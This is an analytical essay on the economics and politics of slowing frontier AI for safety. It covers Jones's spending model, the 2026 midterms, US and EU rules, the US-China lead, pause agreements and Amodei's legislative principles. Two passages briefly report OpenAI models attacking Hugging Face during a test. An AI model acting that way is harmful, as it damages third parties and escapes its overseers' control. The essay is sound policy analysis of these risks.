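Economists can estimate what people would have reason to pay without asking them. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tries this in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with the value of a statistical life, usually about $10 million, which American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

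At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than America's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the payment over that time, paying roughly 5 to 10 per cent of their income each year.

That would be a fair price for eliminating the whole risk, but safety spending may eliminate only part of it. In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction, in a single event ten years from now. No amount of spending can eliminate half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. Jones also assumes that people care only about their own lives and give no weight to future generations.

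When spending is small, the best share of GDP to spend each year is approximately

*s* = *W* − 1/(ξ*T*)

*W* is what people would pay, in years of GDP, to remove the avoidable part of the risk. ξ is the fraction of that avoidable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate, and *T* is the number of years until the danger arrives. After allowing for ageing and discounting, Jones values a person's remaining life in ten years at about 120 years of GDP per person. *W* is therefore 0.5 × 0.01 × 120, or 0.6. Subtracting 1/(ξ*T*), which is 1/(0.5 × 10) or 0.2, leaves 0.4, which means spending 40 per cent of GDP.

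That is too much for the approximation to be accurate. Solving the full model gives 15.8 per cent of GDP in each of the ten years, or about $13,400 per person a year. The chance of extinction would fall from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable, not half | 5.9 |
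| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the avoidable risk, not half | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3 |
| The danger is 20 years away, not ten | 10.2 |
| Future people count too, in equal number to those alive now | 29.5 |

Of these changes, counting future people raises recommended spending the most, and assuming that less of the risk is avoidable lowers it the most. Larger changes can reduce it to zero, which Jones shows is the best level when ξ*TW* is below 1. The baseline value of ξ*TW* is 3, but it would be 0.3 if the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, or 0.6 if spending were only a fifth as effective. Informed people disagree by more than this about both the danger and the value of safety research, so the same method could justify spending a sixth of the economy or none of it.

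To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including a risk from zero to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the simulations, but at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of them. When he raised the maximum risk to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent. These averages depend on the ranges he chose, and nobody has good data on how much risk a dollar of safety spending removes.

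In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner reach a similar figure using a different method. They estimate that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe, even if the danger is as low as Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, believes. But they assume that the payment eliminates the risk, which Jones does not. They also assume that AI will raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year if catastrophe is avoided, which makes survival worth more because people would be unusually rich.

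Jones points out that Americans accepted a cost on this scale during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. The comparison is better evidence for his arithmetic than for political feasibility, because people in the pandemic could see others dying and stayed at home partly to protect themselves. An AI developer that delays a model is guarding against a disaster that may never come, and if the delay works, nobody will see what it prevented.

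Companies have so far paid very little on this scale. The $2.6 billion in quarterly revenue that a six-week delay might cost Anthropic is about 0.01 per cent of annual American GDP. However, Jones is pricing a benefit to the whole population, and a company can't collect payment from everyone it protects. He raises the possibility of a government tax on AI chips to fund safety research.

His estimate also assumes that AI development goes ahead, so it covers spending on safety but not delaying AI. In earlier work, he found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer, and a delay would postpone that benefit.

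The income lost to a delay depends on how much AI would have raised economic growth. If AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, a two-year delay would leave income about 14 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been in every later year, for as long as the faster growth lasted. If AI would raise growth only to 3 per cent, the loss would be about 2 per cent. People who expect AI to transform the economy may therefore see both more danger in it and more to lose from a long delay.

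### Did AI affect the midterms?

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger over data centres helped them in important races. According to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Democrats used voters' unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents in Texas and Ohio, where companies are building many of them.

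Surveys of people who had just voted suggest that AI mattered to many of them. Two-thirds thought it would do society more harm than good (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). Fifty-six per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision (Daily Caller News Foundation, *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*).

The second figure probably exaggerates AI's influence. People who are asked about one issue tend to say it matters, and a voter can call AI a major factor while caring more about prices or the president. Democrats also benefited from a strong national swing and won in places where they had seldom been competitive. Researchers would need to compare similar districts where AI was more or less prominent as an issue to isolate its effect.

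Opposition to data centres is a poor measure of support for a safety tax. Quinnipiac found that 72 per cent of Americans opposed a new data centre in their area, up from 65 per cent in March, but many of them worry about electricity bills or jobs. Those worries don't mean they would accept delaying a model for safety testing, although communities could still slow AI development by blocking enough data centres. Opposition also looks weaker when people can give a neutral answer. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March and found that 49 per cent opposed local construction, 21 per cent favoured it and 30 per cent were neutral.

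The contest between two groups of super PACs was more directly about AI policy. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on an election but can't give the money to a candidate. Public First, which Anthropic helps fund, supports stricter regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants lighter federal rules.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
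|---|---|---|
| Spending, by early counts | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races undecided |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future's better electoral record is weak evidence of what voters wanted, because it supported many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had said or done little about AI. Its riskier choices did badly. Its network spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points.

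Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost his Democratic primary in June despite much heavier spending by his supporters. But Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, were elected to the House with Public First's help. Writing such a law doesn't end a political career, but three races are too few to tell whether it wins votes.

Both groups largely stayed out of the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs changed tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. If so, the industry's money had become a liability for some of the candidates it was meant to help.

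### What governments have done

President Trump opposes a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). On 29 September he announced the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies that provides for independent evaluations of their models and regular meetings on best practice. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. Companies face no legal penalty for breaking the accord, and it does not require them to stop training during an evaluation.

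In Gallup's survey, 72 per cent said that independent experts should test AI systems for safety. The accord meets that demand with little delay to development, because a developer can submit to an evaluation and carry on regardless of the result.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a far more expensive measure. Common Dreams reports that their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. The pause has no fixed length, so it might last months if Congress agreed on regulations quickly, or it could last many years if Congress remained divided.

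By contrast, a federal bill drafted by industry and circulated in October would have overridden certain state AI laws and stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe, according to Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI. He says it is the only federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted, although the company's chief executive has since called for much stronger legislation.

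Federal preemption of state AI laws matters because the states have gone further than Congress. It could override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, among other laws. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to publish safety plans and promptly report serious incidents. Under that law or SB 53, a developer might have to delay a model to keep its own published promises, but neither law sets a waiting period.

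The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate for a full year, the largest possible fine would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. A fine of that size could cost a developer more than a six-week delay.

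But the Commission can act only after it decides that a particular model or developer has broken the rules. A company it bars from Europe could also keep training its models and selling them elsewhere.

The EU has postponed the duties it had planned for high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or banks assess borrowers. These duties include checks before a product goes on sale, which would delay some products. But they target how people use AI and would do little to slow the training of frontier models.

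| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | In force; takes effect January 2027 | Mainly disclosure, with no set delay |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Evaluation and audit, with no set delay |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Postponed | Checks before sale, mainly for specific uses |
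| Sanders and Casar's bill | Introduced, not law | A pause of unknown length and a permanent ban |
| October industry draft | Not law | Would make it harder for the government to block a model |

No measure that governments have adopted requires all frontier developers to wait. The only measure in the table that would is a bill, and it goes much further than most voters say they want. In Quinnipiac's poll, about three in ten respondents chose to stop development until safety could be evaluated, while nearly half preferred to slow it down.

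### Why popular support may not become law

Even when voters overwhelmingly support a policy, politicians may not lose votes for ignoring it. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. A voter who wants slower development but sees no difference between Democrats and Republicans has little reason to switch parties over it. Sixty-seven per cent disapprove of how Trump has handled AI, but the Constitution bars him from another term.

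AI is no longer an obscure issue, though. A Fox News poll in May 2026 found that 40 per cent of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 per cent very urgent (Fox News, *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*). That urgency may still not produce a delay, because people who worry about jobs, electricity prices or loss of human control can all call for regulation, and a politician can satisfy many of them with a law on data centres or worker retraining.

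Companies, by contrast, know which provisions would hurt them. Leading the Future's $54 million is about 2 per cent of the revenue that a six-week delay might cost Anthropic in one quarter. For a company facing that loss, the spending would be worthwhile even with only a one in fifty chance of preventing the delay. An individual voter gains too little from lobbying to spend even a day on it.

Campaign money can also influence legislators without winning elections. Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, argues that Leading the Future tried to frighten legislators away from AI safety by threatening to fund their opponents. This is hard to test because there is no record of the bills that legislators were too afraid to introduce. Public First's spending gives some protection to legislators who take the risk, and in September Brockman withdrew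 a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future's network. But legislators who rely on Public First depend partly on money from Anthropic, which has its own interest in what the law says.

The industry has been less successful at persuading the public. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that when the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June, overriding state AI laws was the least popular proposal tested, and people preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative. But "mandatory standards" could mean anything from an annual audit to a two-year wait, and voters who favor them in a poll may still reject the expensive version. Legislators can therefore pass a weak law and accurately claim that the public supports it.

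The new Congress will also face President Trump, who rejects a slowdown. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Democrats would need Republican support. Although 54 per cent of Republican voters think AI is developing too fast, Republicans in Congress would have to defy their own president to back a delay that he says would help China.

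Until the next president takes office in January 2029, Democrats may find it easier to investigate AI companies than to slow them down. Senator Ed Markey has already promised many subpoenas, which do not need the president's signature and could force companies to disclose incidents or internal warnings. States can also pass stricter laws unless Congress or the courts stop them, and a law in a state with as many customers as California could affect how a company behaves nationwide.

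## Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Some supporters of a slowdown also fear, as opponents of regulation do, that a delay would help China. Amodei wants developers to slow down, but he told CBS News that his plan's "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not, according to *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

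If only American developers pay the safety tax, dangerous capabilities will still arrive, but a Chinese developer may build them first. Anthropic complains that Chinese companies have released near-frontier models without guardrails against misuse. Most of these companies also let anyone download their best models, so they can't recall one that turns out to be dangerous. If a Chinese developer took the lead, the United States would have given up money and time, and the world's most capable AI might be less safe than if American developers had not slowed down. If the first system to improve itself rapidly gave its owner a permanent advantage, nobody could make up the loss later.

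The lead is also short. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks's estimate that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead", so that "every month counts". On that estimate, a two-year delay to verify a system would be at least two and a half times as long as the lead.

This objection assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their present speed if American ones slowed down. There is growing evidence that they couldn't.

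### How far behind is China?

Researchers usually measure the gap by how long ago the best American models performed as well as the best Chinese ones do now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time Chinese developers would need to match today's best American models. The forward-looking gap determines how long the United States could delay without losing its lead, but nobody can observe it, so researchers have to use estimates of the backward-looking gap instead.

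Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. According to NDTV, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, match closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also put open models four months behind closed ones in May 2026. In Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a later Epoch comparison that put China's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests that the gap could widen to nine months.

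Stanford's AI Index appears to contradict these figures, but it measures the lead in performance, not in time, and a small difference in scores may still take months to make up. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes the Index's finding that the gap has "effectively closed", since Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. The gap also depends on when researchers measure it, because it shrinks whenever a strong Chinese model comes out and grows again with the next American release. Late in 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model scored 47.

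### How much does China gain by following?

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, analyzed what would happen to Chinese AI if American development slowed. It estimated that China was six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not follow American ones.

The estimate of the current gap starts from Epoch's average, which dates models by public release. According to the analysis, this understates the lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It puts the correction at about two months, which would make the lead about nine months, but does not include it in the headline estimate.

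The larger figure comes mostly from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how AI capabilities have grown with computing power, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.

The institute attributes most of the difference between 13 months and the observed gap to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Based partly on experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, it estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

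ChinaTalk suspects that following the leader is worth slightly more than that. A developer that waits a few months can buy the same training data for much less and use techniques that others have already paid to prove. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives an example from biology. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

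Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 gives almost exactly the gap Epoch observes. This is weak confirmation, because the evidence on distillation is too thin to rule out an estimate several months higher or lower. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the campaigns Anthropic exposed "very mixed". Moonshot, one of the accused companies, attributes the improvement in its Kimi K3 model to changes in the model's architecture.

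Recent events provide a rough test. Anthropic says that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, and that they may cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. At its third-quarter revenue, that would be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter, although the defences also protect its technology from competitors. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai did not release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November as planned, and that a person familiar with the matter partly blamed such defences.

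We would expect a delay like this if Chinese progress depended on American models. But models are often late for ordinary reasons, and in the same month Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it claims matches models roughly three or four times its size.

### What happens to China if American developers slow down?

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, argues that a slowdown in the United States alone would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. 80,000 Hours expects Chinese developers to match any worrying American model about six months later, so racing ahead gives developers with weaker safeguards the same capabilities sooner.

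How much China slows down depends on what American developers stop doing. ChinaTalk considers two policies separately: holding finished models back for longer, and limiting the computing power or methods developers can use.

If American developers hold each new model for an extra six months, their research can continue at full speed, but Chinese developers go about six months without new American models to learn from. If learning from those models saves them about six months, their releases also slip by about six months, and the gap between released models hardly changes.

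That result depends on how much of the delay reaches China. Suppose that the United States starts seven months ahead in released models, and nine months ahead when unreleased ones count:

| Share of a six-month hold that China also loses | Lead in released models | Lead counting unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 7 months | 15 months |
| Half | 4 months | 12 months |
| None | 1 month | 9 months |

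The top row is close to the most that China could lose, because China gains only six or seven months in total from following American developers. Even in the bottom row, American developers keep their technical lead. They might extend it by using the unreleased models to speed up their own research.

However, by the time a developer delays a release to test a model, the dangerous capability already exists. The OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a company that keeps a model private but uses it for research still exposes others to part of the risk.

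Limiting computing power slows frontier AI development. ChinaTalk expects a limit to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes several times more computing than the last. A developer that gives up half its computing therefore loses much less than half its lead.

The Institute for Progress's figures make it possible to estimate the loss. If a 16-fold advantage in computing is worth 13 months, and *R* is the ratio of American to Chinese computing, the lead from computing alone is

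13 × log *R* / log 16 = 3.25 × log₂ *R* months

A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so the 13-month lead from computing works out to 3.25 months per doubling. If American developers halve their computing, the ratio falls to 8 and that lead falls to 9.75 months.

The next step is to subtract what Chinese developers recover by distillation. They might always recover half the gap, or always recover 6.5 months as long as there is that much to recover:

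| Computing that American developers keep | Lead from computing alone | Lead if distillation recovers half | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |
| A tenth | 2.2 months | 1.1 months | None |

Recovering half seems more realistic, because a follower has less to learn from a leader that is only slightly ahead. These are also the eventual leads, not the leads in the first month after the limit took effect.

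It is also uncertain how many months of lead each doubling of computing provides. If it provides 3.25 months, the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about 13-fold each year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests that it might fall 60-fold, although the paper's discussion includes objections that this is an overestimate. At that rate, halving American computing would shorten the lead from computing by only two months. At threefold a year, which one participant in the same discussion considers too low, the loss would be 7.6 months. That would eliminate the whole present lead if Chinese developers still recovered as many months by distillation as they do now. But if they always recover the same share of the gap, halving American computing would leave three quarters of the present lead, however many months a doubling provides.

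ChinaTalk's conclusion is therefore reasonable for moderate limits but not for the strictest proposals. In one option, Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies devote, for example, at least 70 per cent of their computing to serving customers and 25 per cent to published safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities. If a company now spends half its computing on improving capabilities, as Gan assumed, the limit cuts that share tenfold and reduces the American lead to about a month.

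A complete halt in training would be harsher still. Chinese developers could keep learning from the American models already on the market and might catch up in about seven months. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. To pull ahead, Chinese developers would have to rely on their own computing, and the institute estimates that they would need about 13 months to match the American models that way. The two countries might therefore be roughly level from the seventh month to the thirteenth.

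### What could shrink the lead anyway?

All these estimates assume that Chinese developers don't steal a frontier model's weights. A successful theft could eliminate the lead immediately. During a halt, thieves would have nothing newer to take, but a stolen model would stay at the frontier for longer. China would still need chips to run a stolen model for many users. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek admits it lacks the chips to serve its own best model to most customers.

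Smuggling and overseas rentals reduce that shortage. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* uses a separate model and estimates that rentals provide about a fifth of the total, but a third of the computing power suitable for training frontier models.

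Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required data centres abroad to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10% of these rentals the rule stops, China's frontier computing at the end of 2028 will be just over a month behind where it would otherwise have been. Stopping half would therefore set it back five or six months, though China's AI capabilities would probably be delayed by less.

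Enforcement is uncertain. The rule exempts systems that only recommend content, which could become a loophole depending on how officials interpret it. American authorities are also criminally investigating Megaspeed, an intermediary that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, it expects at least a year between major releases instead of six months.

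China could also make better use of the chips it has. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an earlier forecast, describes a scenario in which China puts most of its computing into one national project. That project would have 10 per cent of the world's AI computing, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for the leading American company. At 3.25 months per doubling, that gap gives the American company a lead of only two to three months, even without distillation.

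A Chinese breakthrough is harder to predict. Chinese developers have made important advances in efficiency, and more than half of the world's top AI researchers, judged by papers at a leading conference, are of Chinese origin. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more computing power can run more experiments, so they should find improvements at least as quickly, and that Chinese discoveries also reach American companies. This is a good reason not to expect China to innovate faster on average, but a Chinese developer could still make a breakthrough and keep it secret, and a longer American delay would allow more time for that to happen.

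China's chipmaking is a slower threat to the American lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, its output would not reach half of Nvidia's. But the United States could undo that advantage by exporting chips. Exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

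### What has China said about pacing?

Chinese commentators in state media have dismissed pacing as a way to contain their country. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert, told the Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the proposals a face-saving excuse for companies whose enormous investments have not yet given them an overwhelming advantage. Anthropic's November delay is a counterexample to Ma's claim, but a delay of six weeks is unlikely to convince a government that suspects a trick.

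Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a reason to think China might not speed up to exploit a delay. It describes a strategy, which some observers call "fast follow", in which China accepts somewhat weaker models for the ten or so years it expects to need to catch up in chip production. A government with that plan would still gladly take the lead if American developers gave it up.

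Officially, China is more positive about talks than about pacing AI development. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" at a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington. The dialogue would meet by November. Three days after the summit, the Express Tribune published *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

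In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China had begun a dialogue on AI. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the two countries are setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and Bessent expects them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that Trump and Xi were to advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen later that month.

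Nothing on the agenda that Bessent described would limit training or computing. The warning channel could help contain an accident, but it would not let either government check whether the other had slowed down. Shared testing methods may be more useful for controlling the pace of development, since governments that wanted to limit dangerous models would first have to agree on how to recognise them.

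### How long a delay could the lead finance?

The lead could finance anything from a few months to two years of delay. The shorter periods below assume that American developers stop training completely while Chinese ones continue at their present speed:

| Assumption | Time until China draws level | Share of a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| China steals the best model's weights | Almost none | Almost none |
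| The UK AI Security Institute's lowest estimate | 4 months | 17% |
| Epoch's average gap | 7 months | 29% |
| Epoch's average plus two months for unreleased models | 9 months | 38% |
| Chinese developers can no longer follow American ones | 13 to 14 months | 54 to 58% |
| The United States and its allies tighten controls | 12 to 24 months | 50 to 100% |

The last row shows the lead that Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure by 2028 if they stopped distillation and the evasion of chip controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both measures, and its estimate depends on governments enforcing them. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) also recommends extending the lead, to give the United States more time to manage the risks and more influence in international negotiations.

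A delay like Anthropic's six weeks seems short enough to preserve the lead in every case except theft, since it would use up about a third of even the four-month lead. A six-month delay would be shorter than the lead on Epoch's average but longer than the lead on the institute's lowest estimate. A government would probably want to keep some of the lead in case its estimate was wrong.

Only the top of Anthropic's range would allow a complete two-year halt. Slowing to half speed for two years would use up less of the lead, because American developers would lose 12 months of progress instead of 24. If they started with a seven-month lead, they would not fall behind as long as Chinese developers lost at least five months too. Five months is less than the 6.5 months that the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation. But capabilities would keep growing during the slowdown, so developers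 would be trying to prove one system safe while building a more powerful one.

If a formal safety guarantee took five years instead of the assumed two, even a 24-month lead would cover less than half the wait.

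## Which arrangements would make the tax easier to pay?

A lead over China gives American developers time to delay for safety only if they don't use it up racing one another. They could agree to slow down, or the law could require it. Either way, someone has to bear the burden of the delay, and someone has to check that every developer is doing its share. The arrangement will last only if a developer stands to lose more by cheating than it gains.

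### How "I will if you will" works

A conditional commitment lets a developer offer to slow down without first giving its rivals a head start, but the wording matters. Suppose two companies each promise to pause if the other does. They would keep their promises if both paused, but also if neither did, so each could wait for the other indefinitely.

Many treaties avoid this problem by taking effect a set time after enough countries have ratified them. Developers could sign the same promise and start their pause thirty days after the last necessary signature, so nobody would have to go first.

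An agreement to pause would have to specify which companies must sign. If six companies must sign, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all six sign is only 53 per cent. Requiring only the three leaders raises the chance to 73 per cent, but the other three could then catch up during the pause.

Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, in June 2026, applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed it as one Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* quotes a similar objection from the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who called the proposal a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" about an option the company did not plan to take. These are good objections to a vague offer, but a company that named the necessary signatories, a starting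 date and an inspection method would take more of a risk, because its rivals might accept.

Inspection is the hardest part. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, but a delayed release doesn't show that the company has paused its research. To check a pause in training, rivals need to know what a company's largest computing clusters are doing, and to check a limit on automated research, they need to know which models are doing it and how much computing those models use.

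Developers also need to detect cheating quickly. Suppose several developers agree to stop training for six weeks, and each will resume as soon as it catches another cheating. A developer that secretly keeps training gains two weeks if the others take two weeks to notice, and the full six if they don't notice before the pause ends. Even perfect inspection would not be enough for developers that prefer to race when everyone else has stopped, as some do in the earlier game. Their agreement would also need a penalty for cheating.

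In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the means to slow AI development deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary "technical and governance tools". The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

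The employees asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown, so their signatures are weak evidence that their companies would accept one. But John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to create common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate. Such knowledge is useful if they are in an assurance game. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

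The statement doesn't specify the tools, but the Institute for Progress (IFP) has made more concrete recommendations. It wants CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, to lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology, provide hardware for testing it, and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' AI computing without their cooperation.

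### What antitrust law allows

American developers can't simply agree to delay new models, because the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without asking about their motives, and they could treat a joint delay the same way. Customers who lost money could sue for three times their loss.

A safety motive might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The court held that this was an argument against competition itself, which the engineers should take to Congress.

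A public offer carries some risk too, since a court may infer an agreement if a rival responds by slowing down. The Federal Trade Commission has brought cases against companies that invited competitors to collude, even when no competitor accepted.

Developers have more freedom to share test methods, warn each other about security flaws or agree on what an evaluator should check, because courts usually weigh the benefits of such cooperation against the harm to competition. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, although a favourable answer wouldn't stop customers or states from suing. And they can lobby Congress together for a law that would slow them all. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need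 government support.

### Amodei's five principles

A law would also bind companies that would never have signed an agreement. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that self-regulation can't be a complete solution because one company's defection could endanger the public. On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation.

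He would start by requiring developers to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, without waiting for the public release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators. thezvi supports this but thinks a reluctant company could probably game any risk report requirement, however it was specified.

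Amodei also proposes that government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models for dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block a model's release, as well as its internal training or use. The government would have to follow a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

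The power over internal training goes further than Amodei's earlier proposal. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft and asked only that the government be able to block or deter their deployment. He thought stronger measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft. He made that proposal in June, before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A power limited to releases would not have prevented the attack, which happened during a test.

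His third principle would put evaluators inside every frontier company, as bank supervisors work inside banks. The fourth would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and the fifth would tie further increases in capability to better safeguards.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, describes how the fifth arrangement would work. An agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds and the safety and security requirements for passing each one. It would block any model that passed a threshold without meeting its requirements, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

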